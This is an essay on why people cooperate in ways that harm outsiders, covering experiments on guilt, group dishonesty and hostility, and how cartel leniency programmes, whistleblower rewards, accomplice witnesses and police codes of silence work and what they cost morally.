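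Haucap and colleagues also measured how prone each player was to guilt and shame by asking how they would react in everyday situations, such as letting a friend down. When cooperation harmed someone, 22 per cent of women with high scores cooperated, compared with 52 per cent of those with low scores. This is more direct evidence for guilt than Engel and Zhurakhovska's argument by elimination, although the measure combines guilt with shame. Harm had little effect on men, whose cooperation fell only from 51 to 46 per cent. Haucap and colleagues suggest that more women in management might therefore reduce harmful cooperation, but their direct test of whether harm affected women more than men gave only a borderline result.

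### What happens when the players meet again?

Partners in all these experiments played one round together, but firms that fix prices may deal with each other for years. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) found in *Conspiracy Against the Public* that harm to outsiders can make people cooperate more when partners play together repeatedly.

In one experiment, 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway played prisoner's dilemmas for about an hour. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the same two players would play another; otherwise, everyone got a new partner. Half the students played the ordinary game. For the other half, each decision to defect also sent about 33 euro cents to an organisation that provides services to students, so whenever both players cooperated, the organisation missed out on about 67 cents.

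At first the students reacted much like those in Bonn. In the opening round, 55 per cent cooperated in the ordinary game and 35 per cent when cooperation cost the student organisation money. But over the whole experiment, they cooperated 37 per cent of the time in the ordinary game and 48 per cent of the time at the organisation's expense. They also kept cooperating with the same partner for longer when the organisation lost money, even though it lost more than the players gained. In the experiment's currency, two cooperators together earned 30 units more than two defectors, and the organisation received 50 less.

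Johnsen and Kvaløy explain this with the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt's theory of why people favour those who give them gifts. On this view, harming outsiders together can bring people closer. A player who expects her partner to defect for the organisation's sake is pleasantly surprised when he cooperates, and so cares more about what happens to him.

This could explain why pairs kept cooperating once they had started. It doesn't explain why, in the last third of the experiment, players were also about 16 points more likely to cooperate in their first round with a new partner, who had not yet done anything to surprise them. The players may have learned that most people in the room were willing to let the organisation lose out.

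The evidence for the reversal is also limited. Each version of the game had only three sessions of 20 students, and the students in a session kept playing one another. A single session that happened to develop a habit of cooperating could raise the average considerably. The statistical tests account for each student making many decisions, but not for students in the same session influencing each other.

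Other repeated games also suggest that harm to outsiders doesn't deter people for long. Zhurakhovska describes an earlier experiment by Engel and Bettina Rockenbach in which groups of four repeatedly contributed to a common fund. They contributed no less when their contributions made three passive outsiders worse off. According to Johnsen and Kvaløy, Klaus Abbink and colleagues found that people playing the parts of briber and official developed lasting relationships even though these harmed others. But Abigail Barr and Danila Serra found that people were less likely to offer bribes when the harm to others was high.

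### Lying together

Some harmful cooperation requires people to back up each other's lies, as when police officers give matching accounts of an arrest. In "The Collaborative Roots of Corruption" (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi studied this with dice. One player rolled a die in private and reported a number to the other, who then did the same. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, both earned nothing. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* explains that pairs played 20 rounds and the computer chose one for payment, so nobody could earn more than €6.

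Over 20 rounds, honest players would match about one time in six, but Weisel and Shalvi's pairs reported matches about four times in five. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* reports that these pairs also reported more matches than people who rolled and reported alone. Wouda and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern but a smaller effect.

*Collaborative Dishonesty: Children Are More Likely to Cheat When They Benefit Together* (2025) reports a similar pattern in schoolchildren, who cheated more when a partner benefited too. The children rolled 25 dice behind a barrier and won stickers for every star they reported. Each die had a star on one side, so an honest child would report about four.

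These games show that people will break a rule for a partner as well as for themselves. They are weaker evidence about harm to outsiders, because only the researcher loses money from the lies, and probably few players think of that loss as harming anyone.

Comparing many such games gives a rough test of whether people lie less when their lies harm someone else. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data on 10,923 people who made 87,771 decisions in 21 tasks. Groups lied more when nobody else suffered for it, which fits the results from Bonn. They also lied more when there was more money to gain. In repeated games, people lied more when their partners did, and lying increased as the game went on.

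The comparison between games with and without a victim is open to doubt, because those games may differ in other ways. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, raised this problem about an earlier meta-analysis of dishonesty, arguing that even experiments in which people simply report a coin flip are too different to combine meaningfully. The problem is less serious for Leib and colleagues' findings on repeated games, because they could follow the same players over time.

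In an article for Scientific American, Leib recommends making the harm from dishonesty more visible and forgiving people who come forward about their part in it. Such forgiveness resembles the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members. If others behave like the students in Stavanger, making the harm more visible might do more to stop people joining a conspiracy than to break one up. The students knew what the organisation would lose in every round, yet they cooperated more as time went on.

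### Does loyalty bring hostility?

A cartel can harm its customers without disliking them. But some evolutionary theorists believe that people's willingness to sacrifice for their own group evolved together with a willingness to hurt other groups. If so, we might expect loyal people to harm outsiders even when their group gains nothing.

For a 2008 paper on "in-group love" and "out-group hate", Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv let members of two groups contribute money to either of two funds. Both funds helped the contributor's own group, but one also took money from the other group. Almost all contributions went to the harmless fund. When members could talk among themselves beforehand, they contributed more to the harmless fund but not to the harmful one.

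Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, found more hostility. In their experiment, 48 students in Lausanne played in groups of three and received 30 units of money in each of six rounds. They could keep the money or put it into three projects. The first doubled their contribution and shared it among their group. The second did the same for their group but took the extra money from another group. The third did nothing but use up their contribution to destroy an equal amount of the other group's money.

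On average, the students put about 9 units into the harmless project, 5 into the one that took from the other group and 1 into pure destruction. So between 30 and 40 per cent of what they gave up went towards harming people who had done nothing to them. Of the 33 students who used the second project, 17 said afterwards that they had wanted to harm the other group, and 12 of those said they had also wanted to help their own. Others said that the project seemed safe or profitable, or that they didn't care which one they used.

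Cacault and colleagues suggest that the players in Halevy's experiment held back because the other group could retaliate, while the victims in Lausanne could not. This is plausible, and bad news for outsiders such as customers and burgled householders, who usually can't retaliate either. But people may also use a strange option just because an experimenter provides it.

In "Social motives in intergroup conflict" (2016), Ori Weisel and Ro'i Zultan varied whether players saw the other side's actions as a threat to their group or to themselves. Those who saw a threat to the group contributed more to the conflict, while those who felt personally threatened tended to keep their money. A gang leader who wants his men to stick together would therefore do well to describe each arrest as an attack on all of them. The prosecutor in the original prisoner's dilemma story makes the threat personal by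 offering each prisoner a separate deal.

Groups can also make people more destructive even without loyalty. In *Anti-Social Behavior in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2018) concluded from early experiments with 2,309 adolescents in Slovakia and Uganda that making decisions in groups increases antisocial behaviour towards outsiders. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) added three experiments, for a total of more than 10,000 people, and looked for the reason.

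One of these experiments involved 795 Slovak university students, who could pay a small amount to reduce a stranger's earnings. They gained nothing by it. The share who did so depended on how they made the decision:

| How students decided | Chose to destroy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 4% |
| In a group of three, where one member's choice counted and nobody learned whose | 13% |
| In a group of three, where members saw one another's choices | 7% |
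| In a group of three that had to discuss and agree | 2% |

Bauer and colleagues think the increase occurs because people feel less responsible when nobody can tell who caused the harm. They found no support for the idea that favouring one's own group explained it. The increase also appeared among 4,243 Slovak adults, and among another 3,349 who could choose to help the stranger instead. Fewer people were destructive in that last experiment, which suggests that experiments offering only harmful options exaggerate how much people want to hurt others.

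This effect could matter for the twenty police officers who sign a false report. An officer may sign because he is loyal to his colleagues, or because he feels that one signature among twenty hardly makes him responsible. Asking each officer for a separate statement would do little to weaken his loyalty, but he could no longer think of himself as just one of twenty signers.

Discussion does not always make groups more considerate. The students who had to agree were deciding whether to pay for pointless harm, so one member questioning the point could have been enough to dissuade the others. Bauer and colleagues note that when a group stands to gain, members who decide together have often been less honest and less generous than individuals. Harmful cooperation usually does benefit the group.

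### Loyalty, cheating and informing

In "Blind loyalty?" (2016), John Angus Hildreth, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman studied whether loyal people cheat for their group. Some of their experiments used groups of three who met briefly and then solved number puzzles separately. Each group earned more when its members claimed to have solved more puzzles, so members could help one another by lying. People who had pledged loyalty to their group generally cheated less than people who hadn't, apparently because the pledge made them think about ethics. But loyal members cheated more when groups competed strongly with each other.

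This would help explain how the same feeling can support honest work in one team and fraud in another. But the evidence needs independent confirmation, because in 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies this, and the investigation did not cover this paper.

In "The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff" (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found that people who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. People describing a time they had reported wrongdoing wrote more about fairness, while those describing a time they had kept quiet wrote more about loyalty. Waytz and colleagues also asked some participants to write an essay in favour of fairness and others in favour of loyalty. Those who wrote about fairness were then more willing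 to report wrongdoing.

The essays matter most here, because people's memories of why they acted may be partly excuses. A short essay can't have changed anyone's character, so it probably changed which principle they had in mind. Sen's account of commitment left open whether a robber would act on loyalty to his partner or on what he owes his victims, and a reminder may sometimes be enough to decide which. A reminder would presumably have less effect on someone deciding whether to report a colleague he has worked with for ten years.

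### From students to gangs, firms and police units

Players in Bonn were randomly assigned to games with or without a bystander, so differences in character are unlikely to explain why those with a bystander cooperated less. The harm itself reduced cooperation, and people gave up a possible gain to spare a stranger. The theory that insiders never think about outsiders is therefore wrong about many ordinary people.

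It is harder to use these results to predict how a cartel or a gang will behave, partly because people usually choose their partners in crime. In Haucap and colleagues' experiment, 38 per cent of players chose the high price even though it harmed someone. If players meet at random, both will choose the high price in about 14 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent when nobody is harmed. But if the willing 38 per cent can recognise one another and pair off, almost all of their pairs will succeed. So guilt might keep most managers out of cartels but do little to weaken the cartels that exist.

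Players in the laboratory were also anonymous, so nobody could punish them for defecting after they left. Outside the laboratory, a gang member who talks may face a beating, and a sales manager who refuses to fix prices may lose his job. People facing such threats might go along with the others however guilty they feel.

The victims also differ, since the bystander in Bonn was one person who might lose €4.80, while a cartel may take a few cents at a time from a million people its managers will never meet. None of these experiments tested whether people feel guiltier when they spread a large harm thinly over many victims. Higher stakes could make people more or less willing to cooperate, because they increase both the temptation and the harm.

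"Nobody Likes a Rat" (2013), by Ernesto Reuben and Matthew Stephenson, describes an experiment that did let groups choose their own members. Members could lie for personal gain and report one another for lying. When membership was fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose whom to admit, even groups without any liars tended to avoid people who had reported others. The new groups then had too few members willing to report, so lying became profitable. Similarly, a police unit with nothing to hide might turn away an officer known for reporting colleagues, and later have nobody willing to report the first member who beats a suspect.

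## How do institutions break up harmful cooperation, and at what moral cost?

Since guilt does little to end an existing conspiracy, institutions try to change what its members gain by staying loyal. The prosecutor in the original story does this by offering each prisoner a better deal if he talks. Competition authorities and legislators have made similar offers general policy, which does some harm to people besides the conspirators.

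### Putting a cartel back in a dilemma

Unlike the two prisoners, a firm that undercuts its partners today loses the benefit of the high price tomorrow. The prospect of that loss can hold a cartel together even without loyalty. Authorities try to break up cartels with leniency programmes, which spare or reduce punishment for a participant in a joint offence who reports it.

Suppose colluding earns each firm 4 per period, after expected fines. A firm that undercuts the others earns 12 once and nothing later, because the others then cut their prices too. It still faces an expected fine of 6 for its part in the cartel, say a one in ten chance of paying 60. Let d be the weight the firm gives to next period's money, so that if d is 0.9, a payment of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today. Colluding indefinitely is then worth 4 + 4d + 4d² + ... = 4/(1 − d).

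Without leniency, a firm that undercuts the cartel gains 12 minus the fine of 6, or 6. Collusion holds if 4/(1 − d) is at least 6, so d must be at least one third. If the firm can escape the fine by reporting the cartel as it cuts its price, it gains the full 12, and d must be at least two thirds. Forgiving only half the fine would make the threshold five ninths.

Very patient firms can still collude. If d is 0.9, the cartel is worth 40 to each member, while a firm that informs on the others in return for immunity gets only 12. The authority would have to pay it more than 28 extra to make informing worthwhile.

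Distrust can lead a firm to report when immunity alone would not. Suppose a patient firm thinks there is a 4 per cent chance in each period that a partner will report, which would end the cartel and leave this firm with the fine of 60. Staying in is then worth only about 10.6, so the firm would rather report first and take 12. Once its partners realise this, they have more reason to fear that the firm will report.

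In a laboratory experiment reported in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found that this kind of distrust seemed to be the main deterrent to cartels. When the first member to report got immunity, a high fine strongly discouraged cartels even if the authority had no chance of discovering them by itself.

### Has leniency worked?

Leniency programmes are hard to evaluate because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find. If a programme improves detection, the number of discovered cartels should rise soon after it starts. If it also deters firms from colluding, the number should later fall. The United States strengthened its programme in 1993, and Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested these predictions on 20 years of American cases and found results consistent with better detection and deterrence.

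*Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) found less evidence that the stronger policy worked. It covers 524 cartels that American prosecutors pursued between 1961 and 2013, which lasted about six years on average where the dates were known. In the 247 cases with enough data to analyse, the policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer cartels forming. Cartels did break up more often when real interest rates were high, which fits the arithmetic, because high rates give firms a reason to put less weight on later profits. Both studies relied on cartels that prosecutors caught, which may not resemble the rest.

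Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers see every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), players formed fewer cartels when there were fines but no leniency, but cartel prices rose. Players reported partners who undercut them, even though they had to pay a fine themselves, and this threat helped keep prices up. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Players seemed to expect prices to stay low after a report, so they had more to lose by provoking one. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the researchers paid players to report.

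So a leniency programme can reduce the number of cartels without helping the customers of those that remain. It can also give the authority a misleading measure of success. Spagnolo and Marvão, in *Cartels and Leniency*, warn that an authority can weaken deterrence by granting generous reductions to win convictions. A firm that expects a large discount whenever it confesses has less to fear from joining another cartel. Of 510 firms that the European Commission fined for collusion between 1998 and 2014, 89 were repeat offenders, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders*. This shows that a conviction often fails to stop a firm from colluding again, though it doesn't prove that leniency caused the repeat offences.

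The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reports that leniency applications in its member countries fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021. They recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, then fell by 20 per cent in 2024 (OECD 2025). Fewer applications could mean that fewer firms are colluding, or that those that do are less afraid of discovery. The OECD suggests several other reasons, including the risk that customers will sue a firm that has confessed.

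That risk puts customers' interests in conflict. A firm that reports may escape the fine but still have to compensate the people it overcharged, as it should. But if reporting exposes the firm in our example to claims of 6 that it would otherwise have avoided, breaking ranks is again worth only 6, and the threshold for d falls back to one third. European law partly addresses this by making the firm with immunity answer mainly to its own customers, while the other members remain liable for the whole cartel's damage ("solidarity" in the old legal sense).

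The economists Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 per cent of leniency applications to the American authorities came only after an investigation had begun. These applicants can provide evidence that investigators would struggle to get otherwise, but the authorities still need other ways of finding cartels.

Leniency remains important, though. According to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*, leniency applications started all three British cartel cases in 2025 and two of the European Commission's three. The law-firm survey *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) puts the worldwide share of cases started this way in 2025 at only 11 per cent, but that figure covers every kind of competition case, including abuses by a single dominant firm, which has no partner to report it.

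### Paying employees to report

Authorities offer leniency to firms, but the people in a firm may have different interests. A sales assistant who knows about a cartel usually gets little of its profit and may lose her job by reporting it. If an authority offers her 15 to 30 per cent of a fine of 60, she could receive between 9 and 18. The firm then has to worry that its own staff, as well as the other firms, might report the cartel.

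Economists have long discussed paying for such information. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, reviewed proposals to reward the first cartel member or manager who brings "hard information" about an undetected cartel. In July 2025 the US Justice Department started a rewards programme with the Postal Service. It covers only crimes that affect the Postal Service, but Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026) expects officials to interpret that condition broadly.

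The Department of Justice paid its first reward to an antitrust whistleblower in January 2026. Its *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* explains that staff at two companies had agreed how much to bid for used cars in online auctions and had placed fake bids in the names of real dealers. EBLOCK, which had bought one of the companies and failed to stop the scheme at once, agreed to pay a fine of $3.28 million. The whistleblower received $1 million, roughly the maximum share. An official said that for companies seeking leniency "the race is faster now", since their employees might report first.

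One award is not enough to show that the programme deters anybody. The programme could even encourage an employee to delay reporting, because a cartel that runs longer may bring a larger fine and so a larger reward. This risk is smaller if several people know about the cartel, since someone else may report it first.

Rewards of this kind are easier to defend than leniency. The employee may have done little wrong, she risks her career, and the money comes from those who broke the law. Some employees will report only for the money, but their reports still benefit buyers of used cars.

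### Making mafiosi talk

A gang can't sue a member who breaks a promise of silence, so it has to keep its members loyal by other means. *Should the police give priority to violence within criminal organizations?* models a gang that can use threats or rewards. If the police concentrate on violence inside gangs, threats become harder to use and rewards more attractive by comparison. That could benefit members but not the public, because a gang that pays its members well may find it easier to recruit.

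Since 1991, Italian law has offered amnesties, protection and financial support to members of criminal organisations who cooperate with prosecutors. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2009), in *Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption*, modelled how generous the amnesty should be. In their model, the best amnesty depends on how well the state can protect a witness, how reliable his testimony is, how strongly the criminals are attached to one another, and how much help they get from corrupt officials. The published version, *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* by Piccolo, Immordino and colleagues, compares Italian data from before and after the law. It concludes that the law appears to have strengthened deterrence and improved prosecution, though how well it worked depended on the efficiency of the courts. Italy was also fighting the Mafia in other ways at the time, so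 it is hard to tell how much the law achieved by itself.

The model also predicts that conviction rates will be lower when there are more witnesses. Counting the mafiosi who talk could therefore mislead in the same way as counting leniency applications.

Protection matters because the Mafia retaliates against witnesses' families. In 1989 it murdered the mother, sister and aunt of Francesco Marino Mannoia, who had begun to cooperate. In 1993 it kidnapped the 12-year-old son of another witness, Santino Di Matteo, held him for more than two years and then strangled him. A state that persuades someone to testify endangers relatives who may have had no part in his crimes or his decision. It should at least offer to protect them before he speaks.

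### Should agreeing to commit a crime be a crime?

Many countries punish the agreement to commit a crime as well as the crime itself. American prosecutors can charge two robbers with both robbery and conspiracy to rob, and a court can sentence them for both. This can look like punishing people twice for one robbery, but the law professor Neal Katyal defended the practice in "Conspiracy Theory" (2003).

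Katyal argues that groups are more dangerous than individuals because they can divide the work, and because members who come to identify with the group may take greater risks and find it harder to pull out. The experiments with Slovak students only partly support him, since the groups that had to discuss and agree were the least destructive.

His other argument is that a separate conspiracy charge gives the prosecutor something to trade for information. If robbery carries four years and conspiracy adds two, she can drop the conspiracy charge against a robber who talks and still have him serve four years. Conspirators who know this will trust each other less. They may tell each other less, use fewer people and avoid writing things down, which makes the group less efficient.

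American federal law holds each conspirator responsible for crimes his partners foreseeably commit in carrying out the plan. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's conviction for offences his brother Walter had committed, some while Daniel was in prison. The rule gives people a reason to be careful about whom they join, and to leave, but it also exposes minor participants to punishments meant for leaders.

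Minor participants also have less to bargain with because they know less. In 1994 a court sentenced Kemba Smith to more than 24 years for her part in her boyfriend's drug ring, although prosecutors accepted that she had never handled the drugs. Her boyfriend had been murdered before she could help the authorities find him, so she had no information left to bargain with. President Clinton commuted her sentence in 2000. Katyal's arguments give good reason to punish conspiracy separately, but not to base each member's sentence on everything the group did.

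### When the supervisor joins in

Institutions often rely on supervisors to catch wrongdoing, but the people they supervise can try to win them over. The economist Jean Tirole studied this in "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986). In his model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor, who sometimes finds evidence about the worker that the owner wants. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker can offer the supervisor a share of the savings to hide it.

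Suppose a city employs an inspector to check new buildings, and a builder will lose 10 if the inspector reports a fault. The builder will pay up to 10 to prevent the report, so the city has to offer the inspector at least 10 for each fault he reports. If one building in five is faulty, a reward of 10 costs the city an average of 2 per building. The city can spend less if it makes bribes harder to use. If the risk of exposure makes a bribe of 10 worth only 6 to the inspector, a reward of 6 is enough.

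The city could also cut the builder's penalty to 7, which would give him less reason to bribe anyone but also less reason to build properly. The threat of bribery would then harm the city even if nobody ever paid a bribe. Tirole similarly found that the threat of collusion can lead the owner to give the worker weaker incentives than he otherwise would.

The defence of paying inspectors this way is that the city is buying work the public needs and an honest inspector betrays nobody by doing it. This argument works only if the inspector cannot forge evidence. If he could invent faults, the reward of 10 would let him demand money from honest builders as well.

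### Why do honest officers protect dishonest ones?

A police officer who hides a colleague's assault on a suspect is also concealing evidence, but usually nobody has bribed him, and he may even dislike what his colleague did. *Why Do Good Cops Defend Bad Cops?* (2004), by the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on loyalty. Mühlheusser and Roider describe the model in *Black Sheep and Walls of Silence* (2005). In their description, a police union can either defend every accused officer or tell the court honestly what it knows. Officers who have done little wrong may prefer a union that defends everybody, because they fear that a court will wrongly find against them.

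Suppose, to simplify, that 90 of 100 accused officers acted properly and 10 did not. If their union defends all 100, its support does not help the court tell the guilty from the innocent. The court then starts from odds of 9 to 1 that an officer is innocent. To be 90 per cent sure that he is guilty, it needs evidence that is 81 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent.

A candid union would refuse to defend nine of the guilty officers and, by mistake, nine of the innocent ones. The court would then think an officer without the union's support as likely to be guilty as innocent, and evidence only nine times as likely if he were guilty as if he were innocent would make it 90 per cent sure of his guilt. The union's candour would help the other 81 innocent officers, but they were already in little danger. A good officer might therefore prefer to protect himself against being one of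 the nine, even though this also protects the officers who beat suspects.

Indiscriminate defence also harms the police. In a lecture summarised in London Business School's *What 'the blue wall of silence' means for police reform*, Benoît points out that the more automatically colleagues defend officers, the less weight their defence carries. When they truthfully defend an innocent officer, nobody may believe them.

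Mühlheusser and Roider instead attribute the silence to officers' dependence on one another. Officers need colleagues who will come quickly when they call for help, and promotion may depend on people they have offended. An officer who reports one colleague shows the others that he is willing to report, so he may lose their cooperation too. In this model, silence is most robust when the honest officer needs the team more than the dishonest one does, because the dishonest officer can then demand silence about his misconduct as a condition of working together.

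The two explanations suggest different remedies. If good officers fear mistaken convictions, fairer and more accurate investigations should make them more willing to talk. If they fear losing their colleagues' help, they need protection at work. A 2000 survey of American officers, which Mühlheusser and Roider cite, favours the second explanation. Forty-six per cent said they had witnessed misconduct and concealed it, and fear of ostracism was among the most common reasons officers gave for keeping quiet.

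More recent research suggests that training and the kind of misconduct matter too. *Breaking the Code of Silence* followed American recruits and found that their time at police academies strengthened their adherence to the code. Changes in adherence were linked to recruits' views about the community, the seriousness of the misconduct and the discipline they expected, but not to their views about how fairly the organisation treated them. A survey of 975 officers in Himachal Pradesh, India, published in 2024, did find a link with fairness inside the organisation. Those officers could more easily imagine reporting a colleague for planting evidence than for using violence on a suspect. Both studies measure what officers say they would do, and it is easier to say they would report a colleague than to report one.

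Officers who oppose misconduct have good reason to expect retaliation. Al-Gharbi (2020) discusses several who lost their jobs or came under pressure after doing so. One of them, Cariol Horne, stopped a fellow officer in Buffalo, New York, from choking a suspect in 2006. The city dismissed her, and a court didn't restore her pension until 2021. Departments that want officers to speak up need to protect them much sooner than that.

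Evidence that doesn't depend on colleagues may help more. *Litigating the Blue Wall of Silence* recounts that after a Chicago officer shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald sixteen times in 2014, the officers at the scene went along with a false official account. A video contradicted it, and prosecutors charged the officer with murder just before the city released the video. In 2019 a judge acquitted three other officers of conspiring to cover up the shooting. An agreement is hard to prove when officers can produce matching reports without openly agreeing to anything.

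The union has a legitimate role, too, because an accused officer deserves a defence, just as an accused robber does, and someone has to provide it. But the union can pay for his lawyer without vouching for his story, and officers who saw what happened don't need to lie to get him a fair hearing.

### What if the informer is lying?

The inspector in Tirole's model can hide evidence but not forge it, whereas a witness who testifies only from memory can do both. This is a serious problem for any practice that rewards testimony, especially one that tries to overcome loyalty. A robber who wants a shorter sentence without betraying his partner can get it by naming an innocent man, if the police believe him.

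*The Snitch System* (2005), a report by Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions, examined the cases of 111 people whom American courts had sentenced to death and later cleared. In 51 of these cases, the conviction had rested at least partly on witnesses with an incentive to lie, including the real killers and jailhouse informers, prisoners who claim that a fellow inmate confessed to them. In 2015 the National Registry of Exonerations found that jailhouse informers had played a part in about 8 per cent of the exonerations it had recorded, and in 23 per cent of those where the defendant had been sentenced to death.

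These figures show that rewarded witnesses have helped convict innocent people of the most serious crimes. We can't calculate from them how often such witnesses lie, because nobody knows how many lies remain undiscovered or how many informers told the truth. Lawyers also examine death penalty cases more closely than other convictions, so they are more likely to find mistakes in them.

In the 1980s, an Italian court sentenced the television presenter Enzo Tortora to ten years for drug trafficking on the word of informers from the Camorra, the Naples Mafia. An appeal court cleared him in 1986. Italian law now requires other evidence to support an accomplice's accusation, as do the laws of California and New York. Since 2001, Italy has also given cooperating witnesses six months to disclose what they know, which makes it harder for them to bring up new crimes later in exchange for more favours.

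Supporters of accomplice testimony can reasonably say that leaders of criminal groups rarely commit crimes in front of honest witnesses, so prosecutors might never convict them without insiders. This is a strong reason to listen to an accomplice who can lead investigators to a body, a bank account or hidden price lists. It is a much weaker reason to believe a cellmate who only reports a conversation nobody else heard, since prosecutors can find his story useful without being able to check it.

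Rewards may be safest in cartel cases for the same reason. Firms leave emails and bidding records, so an employee who invents a price-fixing agreement will usually have trouble producing documents to support the claim. An innocent firm could still confess to avoid a ruinous fine, as innocent defendants do when they accept plea bargains, but investigators can compare its confession with market prices.

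### Who gets off lightly?

Even a truthful informer may receive far less punishment than he deserves. In our original game, if only one of two equally guilty prisoners confesses, their punishments differ by 7 units. The result looks even worse when the informer is the guiltier prisoner.

Giovanni Brusca detonated the bomb that killed the anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone, his wife and three bodyguards in 1992. He also ordered the murder of Di Matteo's son. After his arrest in 1996, Brusca became a cooperating witness himself, and he left prison in 2021 after 25 years. Falcone's sister Maria said the news pained her, but that her brother had wanted the law that allowed Brusca's release and that people had to respect that law.

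Someone who believes that punishment should match guilt can't accept a lighter sentence for an informer merely because he helps convict others, since his usefulness doesn't make his murders less serious. The best defence of leniency is that the state often can't punish everyone fully. If nobody talks, all the offenders may go free, and future victims have a strong objection to that. But this justifies only as much leniency as the state needs to get the information. Italian law now makes most cooperating witnesses serve at least a quarter of their sentence.

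Authorities could refuse leniency to whoever started the conspiracy, and American competition policy has at times excluded a cartel's leader. This seems fair, but it may not help customers. In an early version of their experiment, Bigoni and colleagues (2008) found that excluding the ringleader left deterrence unchanged and raised prices. Perhaps the other firms found it easier to trust a leader who had nothing to gain by reporting them. Price-fixers mainly owe their customers money, so it seems better to give a ringleader immunity and make him repay what he took than to leave his customers paying higher prices. Immunity for a murderer is much harder to justify this way, because nobody can repay a murder.

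### May a state reward betrayal?

An informer who confesses might not wrong his accomplice, who probably had no right to his silence, but the state could still be doing something shameful by encouraging him. Cesare Beccaria, the Italian penal reformer, was torn about this in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764). He objected that a nation that offers impunity to informers authorises a treachery that even criminals despise, and reveals its weakness by asking lawbreakers for help. But he also thought the offer could prevent serious crimes and reassure a frightened public.

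Beccaria preferred a general law to special offers in particular cases. The law would promise impunity to any accomplice who came forward. If everyone knew this in advance, criminals would be afraid to trust one another and might never form a gang. This is the reasoning behind modern leniency programmes. Beccaria also wanted to banish the informer afterwards, and admitted feeling remorse at letting the law use betrayal.

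A general leniency rule is both fairer and more effective than a deal devised for one suspect. Every firm in a cartel can read the leniency policy before it joins and has a chance to report first. A prosecutor who devises a deal for one frightened prisoner has far more power over him and can more easily hint at the testimony she wants.

An American court briefly took the objection to rewards much further. Federal law forbids giving a witness anything of value for his testimony, and in *United States v. Singleton* (1998) three appeal judges held that prosecutors had broken this law by promising leniency to an accomplice. The decision had some logic, since a defence lawyer who paid a witness would be committing a crime. The full court reversed it the following year, holding that the law didn't apply to the government when it offered leniency in the ordinary way. The full court was probably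 right about what legislators had intended, but prosecutors can still offer witnesses rewards that the defence can't. Prosecutors should at least tell the jury what they have promised, as the Supreme Court has required since *Giglio v. United States* (1972).

Rewards for betrayal can also harm people who have nothing to do with the crime. In *Snitching* (2009), the law professor Alexandra Natapoff argues that heavy use of informers damages poor neighbourhoods, where the police may let informers go on committing crimes and residents can't tell who is working for whom. Informers are sometimes in great danger too. After catching 23-year-old Rachel Hoffman with drugs, police in Tallahassee, Florida, sent her in 2008 to buy drugs and a gun from two men, who killed her. The next year, Florida passed a law requiring the police to train officers who use informers and to consider the risks to them.

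The distrust an authority creates is therefore easier to justify in a cartel than in a neighbourhood. Firms that can't trust one another to fix prices will compete, which is what their customers want. Neighbours who suspect one another of informing may stop looking after each other's children or telling the police about a burglary. An occupying army can offer the same rewards for the names of people hiding refugees, so a government that defends its use of informers also has to defend the law they help enforce.
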